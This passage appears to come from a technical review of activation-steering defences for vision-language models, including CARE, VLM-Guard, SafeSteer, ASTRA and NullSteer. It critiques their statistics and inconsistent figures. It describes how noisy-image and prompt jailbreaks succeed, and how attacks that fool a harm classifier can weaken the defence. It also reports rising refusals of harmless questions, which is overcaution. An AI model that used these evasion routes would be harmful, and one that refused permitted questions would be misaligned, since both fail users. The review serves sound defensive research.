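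The random edit may also have been much smaller than CARE's. In Qwen, a random 256-dimensional subspace contains on average about 7% of an activation's squared length. The learned subspace could contain far more, since activations usually vary much more in some directions than in others. Fu and colleagues don't report how much each version changed the activations or how they scaled the random directions, whose length changes the effect of the projection formula as printed. A stronger control would use irrelevant directions but change the activations by the same amount as CARE.

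### ShiftDC and ProFS

In their supplement, Fu and colleagues compare CARE with two more methods on Qwen, again with a noise limit of 64/255. ShiftDC corrects the shift in activations that an unsafe image causes. ProFS, which was designed for text-only language models, removes a subspace associated with toxic text.

| Test | CARE | ShiftDC | ProFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailBreakV | 6.55 | 11.17 | 16.30 |
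| MM-SafetyBench | 8.72 | 10.31 | 13.39 |
| Noise, toxicity | 4.60 | 15.7 | 22.64 |
| Noise, jailbreak | 8.46 | 19.73 | 31.20 |

CARE again has the lowest ASR, but ShiftDC comes closer to it on MM-SafetyBench than any of the five methods in the main comparison. On that benchmark, CARE reduces the ASR by about 15% relative to ShiftDC, while Fu and colleagues report a 44% reduction relative to ASTRA. ShiftDC does much worse on noisy images, where ASTRA comes closer to CARE in both settings.

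Fu and colleagues conclude that a good defence has to model how images and text interact, because methods adapted from text-only models perform poorly against noise. But ProFS, one of those methods, does much better than CARE's own text subspace on MM-SafetyBench (13.39% against 26.73%) and on noise in the toxicity setting (22.64% against 46.13%). Its origin in text-only models therefore can't fully explain its results, which could also depend on how Fu and colleagues adapted it to a vision-language model. They don't describe how they did this.

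### Changes in general ability

CARE lowers some scores on tests of general ability, although Fu and colleagues say in their abstract that it improves safety "without degrading general multimodal capabilities". On MM-Vet, Qwen's score falls by 5.73% and LLaVA's by 3.16%. Qwen also loses about 1% on MMBench. Fu and colleagues describe the changes on ScienceQA as minor. They suggest that MM-Vet scores fall more because its questions require finer reasoning about pictures, and the projection slightly alters the features used in that reasoning.

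It is unclear whether the 5.73% fall is in percentage points or relative to the original score. CARE scores 61.40% on MM-Vet in a separate test. If that score is also for Qwen, a relative fall of 5.73% would be about 3.7 points.

These test sets are small, so chance could account for changes of this size. For a test with n right-or-wrong questions and a proportion p of correct answers, the standard error is

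SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) applies this formula to HumanEval, a benchmark with 164 items, and gets a standard error of 4 percentage points for a model that scores 50%. The figures for CARE's test sets are:

| Test set | Items | CARE's score | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 200 | 82.24% | 2.7 points | ±5.3 points |
| MM-Vet | 100 | 61.40% | at most 4.9 points | at most ±9.5 points |

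The MM-Vet figures are upper limits because MM-Vet gives partial credit, so its scores vary less than if every answer were marked right or wrong. Even so, the reported losses are well within these margins.

The margins apply to a single score, but CARE's effect is the change in score when the same model answers the same questions with and without it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends computing the difference for each question and reporting the standard error of those differences. This can give a much more precise estimate of the change because it removes variation in question difficulty.

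Fu and colleagues report only overall MM-Vet scores, not how many individual answers CARE spoiled or corrected, so it is hard to tell whether Qwen's loss is real or due to chance. Suppose the loss is six points out of 100 and each answer is marked right or wrong. If CARE spoiled six correct answers and changed nothing else, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.4 points, and the loss would probably be real. If it spoiled 13 and corrected seven, the standard error would be about 4.4 points, and the loss could easily be chance. Both models lost points on MM-Vet, which is some evidence of a real effect, but the Qwen result would also be compatible with a loss of ten points or none at all.

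The MMBench score of 82.24% also doesn't fit a single run of 200 questions, since each question is worth half a percentage point. Fu and colleagues may have averaged several runs or used a different number of questions for this test. Averaging would reduce the effect of random variation in the model's answers, but not the error from using only 200 questions.

### Adding Flickr images to the benign set

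When Fu and colleagues added the 500 Flickr samples to the COCO photographs, the scores rose on all three ability benchmarks:

| Benign set | ScienceQA | MMBench | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 81.81% | 82.24% | 61.40% |
| COCO and Flickr | 82.33% | 83.50% | 63.79% |

If this test used Qwen, the gain of 2.39 points on MM-Vet would recover between two-fifths and two-thirds of the loss, depending on how one reads the 5.73%. A gain is plausible because a more varied benign set should make CARE less likely to remove directions that ordinary pictures use. But each gain is small compared with the sampling error, and the paper doesn't report the ASR for the larger benign set. Removing some of the directions that CARE now keeps may have helped to stop attacks, so the gain in ability could have come with some loss of safety.

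### Refusals of harmless questions

With CARE, the model refuses more harmless questions:

| Test | No defence | CARE |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 0% | 1.6% |
| MM-Vet | 0% | 2.5% |
| MMBench | 0% | 0% |
| OR-Bench-1k | 15.09% | 21.9% |

Refusals on OR-Bench-1k, whose harmless questions sound dangerous, rise by 6.8 percentage points, a relative increase of about 45%. Fu and colleagues call the increase moderate. It is unlikely to be due to chance, because with about a thousand questions, as the benchmark's name suggests, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.7 points even without comparing the answers question by question.

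The refusals on MM-Vet explain only part of the lower scores there. Refusing 2.5% of the questions would lower the score by at most 2.5 points out of 100. If Qwen's loss is 3.7 or 5.73 points, the rest must come from worse answers.

There is no obvious reason why removing only malicious directions would cause more refusals, since this does not push activations towards refusal. But CARE also adds a benign term and may remove more than the whole malicious component, and either could move some harmless inputs closer to refusal. Running CARE on OR-Bench-1k with a strength of 1 and no benign term would test this.

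Fu and colleagues do not report over-refusal rates for the other defences, so it is unclear whether CARE's lower ASR comes with more over-refusal.

### Figures that disagree

Several of the figures that Fu and colleagues report differ from one part of the paper or supplement to another:

| Result | Main comparison | Elsewhere | Conclusion affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, no defence, JailBreakV | 45.71% | 22.03% (ablations) | How much CARE helps |
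| LLaVA with CARE, toxicity noise, 64/255 | 12.78% | 14.78% (ablations) | None: ASTRA's rate is 16.37% |
| LLaVA with CARE, jailbreak noise, 64/255 | 8.46% | 15.12% (ablations) | Whether CARE does better than ASTRA, at 14.85% |
| Qwen with CARE, jailbreak noise, 64/255 | 10.68% | 8.46% (ShiftDC comparison) | None: ShiftDC's rate is 19.73% |
| LLaVA noise averages for CAST and CARE | 46.4% and 12.8% | 48.7% and 12.4% (text) | CARE's rate is 3.6 times lower, not 3.9 |

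Qwen's 8.46% in the comparison with ShiftDC is the same as LLaVA's figure in the main comparison, so it may be a copying error. LLaVA's MM-Vet score falls by 3.16%, although the text gives 3% as the maximum change in its ability scores.

The most serious discrepancy is in LLaVA's attack success rate on JailBreakV without a defence, which is given as 45.71% in one place and 22.03% in another. CARE's rate is 7.03% in both, so it prevents 85% of successful attacks if the first figure is right, but 68% if the second is. The lower figure would also mean that Refusal Pairs (32.81%) and CAST (25.03%) make LLaVA less safe. The two undefended rates could come from different samples of JailBreakV, but CARE would then be unlikely to score exactly 7.03% on both.

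The choice of layers may also depend on the undefended rate. When CARE was tested at different depths in LLaVA, average ASR ranged from 21.7% in the middle layers to 26.8% in the early ones. Fu and colleagues don't say which attacks they used. If the attacks came from JailBreakV, CARE helped at every depth given an undefended rate of 45.71%, but given a rate of 22.03%, it made almost no difference in the middle layers and slightly raised ASR elsewhere. Rerunning the undefended model on the same JailBreakV sample would show which rate is right.

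## VLM-Guard and SafeSteer: subspaces from paired differences

VLM-Guard and SafeSteer, two defences that predate CARE, start from differences between activations, whereas CARE compares the spread of malicious activations with that of benign ones and ignores the gap between their means. VLM-Guard (*VLM-GUARD*, 2025) subtracts the activations of harmless questions from those of harmful ones. SafeSteer (Zeng and colleagues) subtracts an input's activation without a safety instruction from the same input's activation with one. Each method stacks many differences into a matrix and uses singular value decomposition (SVD) to find the main directions. VLM-Guard then edits the model's activations along those directions, while SafeSteer uses them to refine a steering vector before adding it. Both depend on a check for harmful intent to decide how to steer.

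### Singular value decomposition of differences

Let aᵢ be the difference between the two activations in pair number i. With N pairs, the differences form a matrix A with N rows, which SVD writes as

A = UΣVᵀ

The columns of V, called right singular vectors, are directions in activation space. The first column, v₁, is the vector v of length one that maximises

(a₁ᵀv)² + (a₂ᵀv)² + … + (a_Nᵀv)²

Each later column maximises the same sum among directions perpendicular to the earlier columns. The columns are therefore orthonormal, so I − VVᵀ is a true projection without the corrections that CARE's printed formula needs.

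The sum depends on both the average difference, ā, and the covariance of the differences, C_a:

AᵀA/N = C_a + āāᵀ

If harmful questions shift every activation by the same vector, C_a is zero and v₁ points along that vector. CARE's covariance ratio would miss this shift. But SVD does not divide by the benign variance, so a direction can rank first just because activations vary a lot along it.

Pairing harmful and harmless questions on the same topic limits this problem. Suppose the horizontal axis represents a question's topic and the vertical axis its harmfulness. Two harmless questions lie at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), and harmful questions on the same two topics lie at (−3, 2) and (3, 2).

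| Pairing | Differences | Average difference | First singular vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same topic | (0, 2) and (0, 2) | (0, 2) | Vertical: harmfulness |
| Topics swapped | (−6, 2) and (6, 2) | (0, 2) | Horizontal: topic |

The average difference is the same either way, but bad pairing makes SVD pick the topic.

VLM-Guard takes its questions from *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yin and colleagues, 2024), which introduced 100 pairs, each with one harmful and one harmless question. Both questions in a pair use the same verb, as in "How to capture someone against their will" and "How to capture precious moments with a camera". The harmful questions average 14.0 tokens and the harmless ones 13.8. VLM-Guard's developers drew 64 questions of each kind at random and don't say whether they kept the pairs together.

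*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) points out that if every pair differs by the same vector, the mean of the differences recovers it exactly, but PCA may not. PCA first centres the differences by subtracting their mean, which in this case leaves nothing. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) flips the sign of each difference at random before applying PCA, which brings the mean close to zero, so centring removes very little. The formulas for VLM-Guard and SafeSteer contain no centring step, so they avoid the problem.

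Keeping only the top singular vectors of the paired differences can help when the differences are noisy. *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* (2024), which describes ProFS, models each difference as a toxic signal plus noise. Once the direction of the average activation is removed, the top singular vectors span the toxic subspace exactly if there is no noise, and approximately if there is.

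### How VLM-Guard edits an activation

VLM-Guard learns its directions from text alone. It runs the 128 questions through the language backbone of LLaVA-1.5-7B, records the activation at the last input token in each layer, and keeps the first m right singular vectors as the columns of V. The paper gives no value for m. For a new input with last-token activation h, the method has three steps:

1. Remove the part of h in the subspace: h′ = h − VVᵀh.
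2. Check for harmful intent. The gate g is 1 if v₁ᵀh > 0, and 0 otherwise.
3. If the gate is open, add α·VVᵀh to the activations at all token positions, where α sets the strength.

The gate comes from *InferAligner* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), whose version has an extra term, b. That version opens when sᵀh + b > 0, where s is a difference-of-means vector and b sets the threshold for sᵀh at its average over the training examples. Suppose sᵀh is around 7 for harmful questions and around 5 for harmless ones. With b = −6, the gate opens only for the harmful questions, but without b it opens for both.

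SVD also doesn't determine the sign of v₁, so −v₁ is equally valid. With the sign reversed, the readings in this example would be −7 and −5, and the gate would never open. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, compares the average readings of positive and negative examples and flips the direction if necessary. VLM-Guard describes no such check, although its code may include one.

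### Removing a signal and then amplifying it

VLM-Guard's first step removes the directions that distinguish harmful questions from harmless ones, and its third step strengthens them. Whether this makes sense depends on which activation the later steps use. If they use h′, then v₁ᵀh′ is exactly zero, so the gate stays closed, the third step adds nothing, and the method only removes the signal of harm.

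If the later steps use the original h, the last token ends up with

h − VVᵀh + αg·VVᵀh

The method removes a harmless input's component in the subspace and multiplies a flagged input's component by α, so α = 1 leaves the flagged input's last token unchanged. On this reading, the method makes sense as a way to move the two kinds of input further apart. But the gate becomes critical, because an attack it misses loses the signal that might have led the model to refuse.

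Experiments on text-only models suggest that this loss could be serious. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found that deleting a direction learned from safety refusals made refusals of harmful requests collapse. That direction was also a difference between prompts that call for refusal and harmless ones, so it resembles what VLM-Guard removes.

VLM-Guard justifies the removal differently, as a way to minimise the influence of the image. But it learns the directions from pairs of text-only questions, so removing them would cancel only the part of an image's effect that happens to lie in the same subspace. CMRM and TBOP instead measure the shift that an image causes and remove that shift.

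It is also uncertain whether amplifying the signal of harm leads to refusal, because a model can apparently represent harm without linking it to refusal. InferAligner tested a related question on LLaMA2 models fine-tuned for finance, medicine and mathematics. Adding a model's own harmful-minus-harmless vector barely lowered the ASR. Subtracting it did lower the ASR, but the answers became unclear and sometimes irrelevant. Adding a vector from LLaMA2-Chat, a related model with safety training, produced clear refusals.

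VLM-Guard uses LLaVA's own backbone, so it resembles the version that failed. However, that backbone already refuses most harmful text, and does so more reliably than the fine-tuned LLaMA2 models did, so its harm directions may be better connected to refusal. A separate concern is that VLM-Guard adds a multiple of the component already present, so an attack that disguises its intent and leaves only a tenth of the usual signal gets a tenth of the usual steering. InferAligner instead adds a fixed vector once its gate opens.

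### Results for VLM-Guard

VLM-Guard tests its method on LLaVA-1.5-7B, with Llama Guard as the judge. Each row below covers 100 requests. In the jailbreak rows, harmful requests are wrapped in prompts such as role-play. MM-Harmful Bench, which Wang and colleagues built for InferAligner, contains requests that need both the picture and the text. Self-Reminder and Goal Priority are defences that only add instructions to the prompt.

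| ASR (%) | No defence | Self-Reminder | Goal Priority | VLM-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 15 | 12 | 10 | 4 |
| Text only, jailbreak | 42 | 38 | 19 | 6 |
| Blank image | 34 | 32 | 24 | 6 |
| Blank image, jailbreak | 46 | 41 | 35 | 7 |
| MM-Harmful Bench | 72 | 10 | 13 | 6 |

VLM-Guard's advantage is clearest against jailbreak prompts. On MM-Harmful Bench, Self-Reminder lowers the ASR to 10% just by rewording the prompt, and with 100 requests, VLM-Guard's four-point lead could easily be chance. InferAligner, which has no projection step, made LLaVA refuse every request on the same benchmark using vectors from LLaMA2-Chat, though GPT-4V judged those answers, so the two results are not strictly comparable. VLM-Guard includes neither a comparison with InferAligner nor a test of its own method without the projection, so it is unclear whether removing the subspace contributes anything.

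They measured quality by perplexity, which shows how predictable an answer is to another language model, here Llama-2-7b-chat. Lower values suggest more fluent text. Perplexity rose slightly, from 12.24 to 13.14 with a blank image and from 12.33 to 13.11 on MM-Harmful Bench. This is reasonable evidence that the model did not lower its ASR by writing gibberish. But a stock refusal is also fluent, and the reported values all come from answers to harmful requests. A model that refused every question, including harmless ones, could have had the same ASR and perplexity. The tests also would not reveal a gate that was always open. Measuring the effect on ordinary use would require an ability benchmark such as MM-Vet and an over-refusal test.

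The diagnosis behind VLM-Guard is also open to question. Its developers argue that an image blurs the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, and they show a two-dimensional plot in which a blank image brings the two groups of activations closer together. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, studied refusals instead of activations. They gave 17 models, in 22 settings, 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky, and separated two quantities:

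- separation: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- threshold: c = −½(z(H) + z(F))

H and F are the shares of harmful and harmless requests that the model refuses, and z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution. In one of their models, a LLaVA-1.5-7B checkpoint called Clean, adding a blank image cut refusals of harmful requests from 61.8% to 29.3% and refusals of harmless ones from 20.9% to 4.8%. By their formula, the separation is about 1.1 both with and without the image, so the image made the model less likely to refuse either kind of request but no worse at distinguishing them.

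The blank image clearly made models stricter in 10 of the 22 settings and more permissive in 7. A second LLaVA-1.5-7B checkpoint, Mixed, became stricter. VLM-Guard's premise therefore holds for only some models, and VLM-Guard tested only one.

### How SafeSteer builds its vector

SafeSteer starts from a safety prefix, an instruction that begins "As an AI assistant". For an image I, a text prompt T and a prefix s, Zeng and colleagues define the raw steering vector as the change that the prefix causes at a chosen layer:

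v_raw = a(I, T with s) − a(I, T)

SafeSteer collects these vectors for a mixture of malicious and benign inputs, stacks them, applies SVD, and keeps the top five right singular vectors as the columns of a matrix B. These columns span its safety subspace, which contains the main directions in which the prefix moves activations, whether or not the input is harmful.

When a new input arrives, SafeSteer computes its raw vector and splits it in two:

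v_proj = BBᵀv_raw

v_residual = v_raw − v_proj

It then recombines the parts with different weights:

v_final = γ_amp·v_proj + γ_sup·v_residual

Here γ_amp > 1 and 0 ≤ γ_sup < 1. The next step rescales v_final to length one, so only the ratio of the two weights matters. For example, if v_raw = (3, 4) and the subspace is the horizontal axis, weights of 1.5 and 0.5 give (4.5, 2). This turns a vector that was mostly perpendicular to the subspace into one that points mostly along it. The operation never projects the model's activation, so it deletes nothing the model has computed about the picture or the question.

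SafeSteer needs more than the prefix to determine when to steer. Zheng and colleagues examined eight text-only chat models and found that safety prompts moved the representations of harmful and harmless questions in similar directions, towards refusal. The two groups were already well separated, and the prompts did not noticeably improve the separation. In Vicuna-v1.5, the model family that supplies LLaVA-1.5's backbone, one such prompt reduced compliance with harmful questions from 21% to 5% but increased refusal of harmless ones from 1% to 8%.

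SafeSteer therefore adds a classifier, a small neural network that reads the last token's activations in the last few layers and estimates the probability p that the input is malicious. This sets the strength and sign of the steering:

α = α_init·(2p − 1)

h_new = h + α·‖h‖·v_final/‖v_final‖

Zeng and colleagues got the best results on LLaVA with α_init = 1, steering near layer 15 for the first 30 tokens of the answer. At that setting, SafeSteer adds a vector with the same norm as the activation when p = 1, nothing when p = 0.5, and a vector of the same norm in the opposite direction when p = 0. They intend the reversed vector to make answers to harmless questions more informative. If p is above 0.5, SafeSteer also applies the safety prefix to the response.

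Mistakes by the harm check have similar consequences in the two methods, if VLM-Guard's later steps use the original activation:

| Input and verdict | VLM-Guard | SafeSteer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged | Amplifies the harm signal | Adds the prefix and steers towards safety |
| Harmful, missed | Deletes the harm signal | Steers away from safety |
| Harmless, passed | Deletes the harm signal | Steers away from safety |
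| Harmless, flagged | Amplifies the harm signal | Adds the prefix and steers towards safety |

An attack that fools either check could therefore be more likely to succeed than it would be with no defence.

### What the subspace adds

Zeng and colleagues added SafeSteer's parts to LLaVA-1.5 one at a time. The ASR covers 320 attack inputs.

| Configuration | ASR | Successful attacks | MM-Vet score |
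|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 62.8% | 201 | 28.1 |
| Safety prefix on every input | 21.2% | 68 | 9.2 |
| Prefix only when the classifier flags harm | 21.2% | 68 | 27.8 |
| Raw steering vector added | 13.4% | 43 | 28.0 |
| Subspace reconstruction added | 10.9% | 35 | 29.7 |
| Adaptive strength added (full SafeSteer) | 5.9% | 19 | 29.8 |

The prefix accounts for most of the safety improvement, stopping 133 of the 201 successful attacks, but it also lowers the model's MM-Vet score by two-thirds. The classifier recovers nearly all of that loss without increasing the total number of successful attacks. The model therefore keeps its ordinary ability mainly because the classifier prevents the prefix from being applied to MM-Vet questions.

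The subspace, which Zeng and colleagues present as their central innovation, stops eight more attacks. This gain is half that from adaptive strength and could be due to chance. As with CARE's MM-Vet scores, checking this would require an item-by-item comparison, because the total would be the same whether the reconstruction blocked eight attacks or blocked 28 and let 20 new ones through. The MM-Vet score also rises by 1.7 points, but with 218 questions, a single score has a standard error of up to about three points.

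A test of different subspace sizes gives the idea some further support. Five directions produced both the lowest ASR and the highest MM-Vet score, and larger subspaces did worse. Zeng and colleagues conclude that later directions are mostly noise. The average of many raw vectors would be a useful comparison. Their SVD has no centring step, so if the prefix moves most inputs the same way, the first direction should lie close to that average and the other four might add little.

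### Eight attacks on forty requests

The 320 inputs come from 40 requests in the illegal-activity category of MM-SafetyBench. Zeng and colleagues made eight versions of each request, one with a blank image and seven using jailbreak methods, including FigStep's written instructions and several kinds of image noise. The table gives the average ASR over the eight versions, followed by the standard deviation across them, in percentage points. SCANS is a conditional steering method. ETA checks the input and the draft answer, and searches for a safer answer if it finds a problem.

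| Defence | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8 ± 24.1 | 25.6 ± 32.0 | 24.4 ± 30.1 |
| ASTRA | 9.7 ± 9.6 | 22.5 ± 30.6 | 9.1 ± 10.2 |
| SCANS | 25.6 ± 13.1 | 12.5 ± 15.7 | 13.1 ± 32.9 |
| ETA | 20.0 ± 16.8 | 3.1 ± 4.3 | 5.0 ± 4.7 |
| SafeSteer | 5.9 ± 3.9 | 1.8 ± 3.5 | 3.7 ± 3.1 |

SafeSteer has the lowest average on every model, with a clear lead over ETA on LLaVA. On the other two models the lead is four successful attacks out of 320.

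An average ASR close to zero leaves little room for spread, so the small spread is limited evidence for Zeng and colleagues' claim that SafeSteer generalises. With 40 requests per attack and the same true ASR of 5.9% for every attack, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3.7 points, almost exactly what they found on LLaVA. The results are therefore consistent with equal protection against all eight attacks, but 40 requests per attack are too few to reliably detect moderate differences. On LLaVA, the observed ASR ranges from 0% for one attack to 12.5% (five requests) for another.

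A second test used 30 questions from each of five MM-SafetyBench scenarios, with three kinds of picture. SafeSteer cut LLaVA's ASR from 57.3% to 5.1%, compared with 13.3% for ASTRA. On MiniGPT-4, the reported averages are 5.1% for SafeSteer and 5.3% for ETA, but SafeSteer's entry for fraud lists an ASR of 13.3% alongside four successes in 90, which would be 4.4%. If 13.3% is right, SafeSteer's average is 6.9%, which is worse than ETA's.

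The MM-Vet score rose only for LLaVA. It fell slightly for MiniGPT-4, from 23.3 to 23.0, and for Qwen2.5-VL, from 52.6 to 52.5. With SafeSteer, LLaVA took an average of 2.05 seconds to answer an MM-Vet question, 20% longer than the 1.71 seconds it took without SafeSteer.

### How far to trust the classifier

Zeng and colleagues report that the classifier separates malicious from benign inputs almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.993 on every model. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. All the benign inputs came from MM-Vet, whose questions involve tasks like reading a sign or doing a sum. A classifier that reacted to any mention of crime would pass this test, and one that recognised the format of a jailbreak might too. AUROC also measures only the ranking of scores,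 so it doesn't show how well the classifier separates inputs at p = 0.5, the fixed point where SafeSteer reverses its steering.

Similar classifiers for text prompts have failed on prompts unlike those they were trained on. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained linear classifiers on the last token's activation. One classifier for Llama-3.1-8B was 99.5% accurate on held-out examples from its training datasets, but caught only 29.0% of harmful requests from HarmBench and 41.7% from AdvBench. They then rewrote harmful questions as harmless ones with the same structure, for example turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. A classifier trained on AdvBench recognised only 20.6% of the rewritten AdvBench questions as harmless. After a further rewording that changed the structure, it recognised 96.0%. Classifiers also wrongly flagged 40%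 to 80% of the safe questions in XSTest, such as how to kill a Python process.

Other results are less discouraging. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) tested classifiers for three open-weight models on text datasets left out of training. It cites earlier work by Fomin in which this kind of test lowered AUROC by 8 to 16 points. Adding a short instruction that asked the model to classify the input recovered up to about four points, and the meaningless labels A and B worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign".

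*Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests detectors on attacks that include images. An earlier detector, HiddenDetect, had an AUROC of 0.99 against one attack on LLaVA but 0.33 against another. The paper's new detector is trained on safe inputs and ordinary harmful ones, but no jailbreaks, and flags inputs whose activation patterns differ from those of safe inputs. Its lowest AUROC across six attacks on LLaVA was 0.96. SafeSteer could use a detector of this kind, though the detector would still need testing on harmless requests that sound dangerous.

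SafeSteer's ablation allows a rough estimate of how much false alarms would lower scores on ordinary questions. LLaVA scored 29.8 on MM-Vet with the full method and 9.2 when every input got the prefix. If the classifier wrongly flagged 10% of questions of similar difficulty, the score would fall to about 27.7. At 40%, the low end of the false alarm rates on XSTest, it would be about 21.6. Zeng and colleagues could measure the actual rate by pairing XSTest and OR-Bench questions with ordinary photographs and counting how many get a p above 0.5.

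## ASTRA and NullSteer: limiting the effect on benign inputs

ASTRA and NullSteer compute the size of each edit from the activation itself, so an ordinary question should get a small edit or none. Unlike VLM-Guard and SafeSteer, they do not use a separate check for harmful intent. ASTRA, by Wang and colleagues, learns one harmful direction and subtracts it only from activations that point along it. NullSteer, by Zhu and colleagues, learns which directions the activations of harmless inputs lie along and leaves those directions unchanged. Both methods edit a single middle layer, which is layer 14 in models with 7 billion parameters and layer 20 in models with 13 billion.

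### Finding the image tokens behind a jailbreak

ASTRA's steering vector comes from 16 ImageNet photographs with noise added by projected gradient descent. Some tokens of a noisy picture contribute much more to the attack than others, so Wang and colleagues look for those first:

1. Pair the picture with a harmful instruction and mask a random set of its image tokens. Let gᵢ be 0 for a masked token and 1 for any other.
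2. Compute f(g), the log probability that the model starts its answer with "Sure".
3. Repeat this for 96 different masks.
4. Fit a linear model, f(g) ≈ w₀ + w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + …, in which each weight estimates how much one token contributes to the jailbreak.
5. Select the 15 tokens with the largest weights.

LLaVA represents an image as 576 tokens, so 96 masks are too few for ordinary regression to determine every weight. Wang and colleagues therefore use Lasso, a form of regression that sets many weights to zero by penalising the sum of their absolute values. This suits the problem if only a few tokens matter and their effects roughly add up.

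ASTRA then runs each picture with an empty user query, once intact and once with the 15 tokens masked, and records the activation a at the last input token:

v = mean[a(noisy picture) − a(noisy picture with 15 tokens masked)]

Both activations in a pair come from the same picture, so subtracting one from the other cancels most of the picture's content. The empty query keeps the vector from depending on any one instruction.

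### A strength that depends on the activation

While the model writes its answer, ASTRA edits the activation h of each new token:

h′ = h − α · max(cos θ, 0) · ‖h‖ · v̂

Here v̂ is v scaled to length one, α sets the strength, and θ is the angle between v and h − h₀. The reference point h₀ is the average activation when the model describes 21 ordinary photographs. If h − h₀ points away from the harmful direction v, the cosine is negative and ASTRA leaves h unchanged.

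The link to projection is clearest when h₀ is zero. Then cos θ · ‖h‖ equals v̂ᵀh, the component of h along v, and the edit becomes

h′ = h − α · max(v̂ᵀh, 0) · v̂

With α = 1, this applies the orthogonal projection I − v̂v̂ᵀ to activations with a positive component along v and leaves the rest unchanged. It is a one-sided version of what CARE aims to do, with a one-dimensional malicious subspace.

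Wang and colleagues use values of α from 5 to 15, chosen on validation data. With h₀ = 0 and α = 7, the edit would multiply a positive component by −6, so it would reverse the harmful component rather than delete it.

ASTRA measures activations from h₀ because they tend to cluster around a point far from the origin, where their angles with v are almost the same. Measuring from h₀ separates them better, but the steering strength then depends on an activation's direction from h₀ and hardly at all on its distance. For example, if h₀ = (10, 1) and v points straight up, the activations (10, 3) and (10, 1.1) are both directly above h₀. Each has a cosine of 1 with v and loses about 10α, although the first is 20 times as far from h₀ as the second.

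Edits to harmless inputs should be small because two unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. With 3,584 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and v typically has a magnitude of about 0.017. At α = 7, the edit would be about 12% of the activation's length when the cosine is positive, and zero otherwise. This is a rough estimate because real activations are not spread evenly in all directions.

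Token selection and the reference point both make a large difference. The table shows averages over four noise limits on Qwen2-VL, computed from Wang and colleagues' results. The "whole picture" versions build the vector by comparing the noisy picture with an empty one.

| Version of ASTRA | Toxicity score | ASR, jailbreak setting |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 52.8 | 71.5% |
| Whole picture, without h₀ | 41.5 | 61.1% |
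| Selected tokens, without h₀ | 31.7 | 49.8% |
| Whole picture, with h₀ | 25.0 | 39.9% |
| Selected tokens, with h₀ | 5.9 | 11.2% |

They don't say whether they chose a new α for each version. Dropping h₀ changes the size of the edits, so a different α might narrow some of these gaps.

ASTRA moves activations away from harm but not toward refusal, and some of the sample answers are not refusals. The defended LLaVA described a lizard on a branch and suggested that someone had altered the picture when asked for a plan to manipulate stock prices. MiniGPT-4 replied that the image wasn't showing up when asked for a computer virus. These answers are harmless, but they would confuse a user who had asked an innocent question.

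### Protecting benign activations

NullSteer adds a correction that is a linear function of the activation:

h′ = h + λΔh

If an activation has d numbers, Δ is a d × d matrix, and λ sets the strength. For a benign activation, the correction should be zero. With N_b benign activations as the columns of a matrix H_b, this requirement is

ΔH_b = 0

Each row of Δ must therefore be orthogonal to every benign activation. The vectors with this property form the null space of H_b.

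To find the null space, NullSteer computes H_bH_bᵀ, which is always d × d however many samples there are. This matrix has the same null space because

xᵀH_bH_bᵀx = ‖H_bᵀx‖²

and the right-hand side is zero only if x is at right angles to every benign activation. NullSteer then finds the eigenvectors of H_bH_bᵀ, keeps those whose eigenvalues are zero or nearly zero as the columns of a matrix Û, and computes

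P = ÛÛᵀ

The eigenvectors are orthonormal, so P is a projection. If the eigenvalues are exactly zero, then PH_b = 0. Any matrix of the form Δ = WP then meets the requirement, because ΔH_b = WPH_b = 0.

That leaves W free, and NullSteer chooses it by regression on malicious activations. Let H_m hold these activations as columns, let X = PH_m, and let R hold the desired correction for each one. The basic objective is to minimise

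‖WX − R‖² + α‖WP‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The first term brings the corrections close to R, and the second keeps them from growing too large. This α is unrelated to ASTRA's. Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero gives

(WX − R)Xᵀ + αWPPᵀ = 0

W = RXᵀ(XXᵀ + αPPᵀ)⁺

The symbol ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, which inverts a matrix only along the directions it does not map to zero. The matrix here has no ordinary inverse because P has removed the benign directions.

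Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) had already derived this solution for text-only language models in *AlphaSteer*. In their version, every column of R is the same difference-of-means refusal vector. Zhu and colleagues also describe steering towards a refusal direction, but they define the columns of R as the hidden states of a refusing model. Taken literally, this would add the entire refusal activation to h, but reaching that activation requires adding the refusal activation minus h. Zhu and colleagues' code may use a difference vector, as AlphaSteer does.

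### A three-dimensional example

Suppose activations have three dimensions and the benign samples are (2, 0, 0) and (4, 0, 0), so there is one benign direction. Then

H_bH_bᵀ = diag(20, 0, 0),  P = diag(0, 1, 1)

Let the only malicious sample be (3, 1, 2) and the desired correction r = (0, 5, 0). Projection gives x = (0, 1, 2), whose squared length is 5. With a negligible penalty α, the regression gives Δ = rxᵀ/5, so the correction for any activation h is

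Δh = (0, h₂ + 2h₃, 0)

With λ = 1, the results are:

| Input | h | Correction | h′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign sample | (4, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0) |
| Malicious sample | (3, 1, 2) | (0, 5, 0) | (3, 6, 2) |
| New harmless input | (4, 0, 1) | (0, 2, 0) | (4, 2, 1) |
| New attack | (3, 1, −1) | (0, −1, 0) | (3, 0, −1) |

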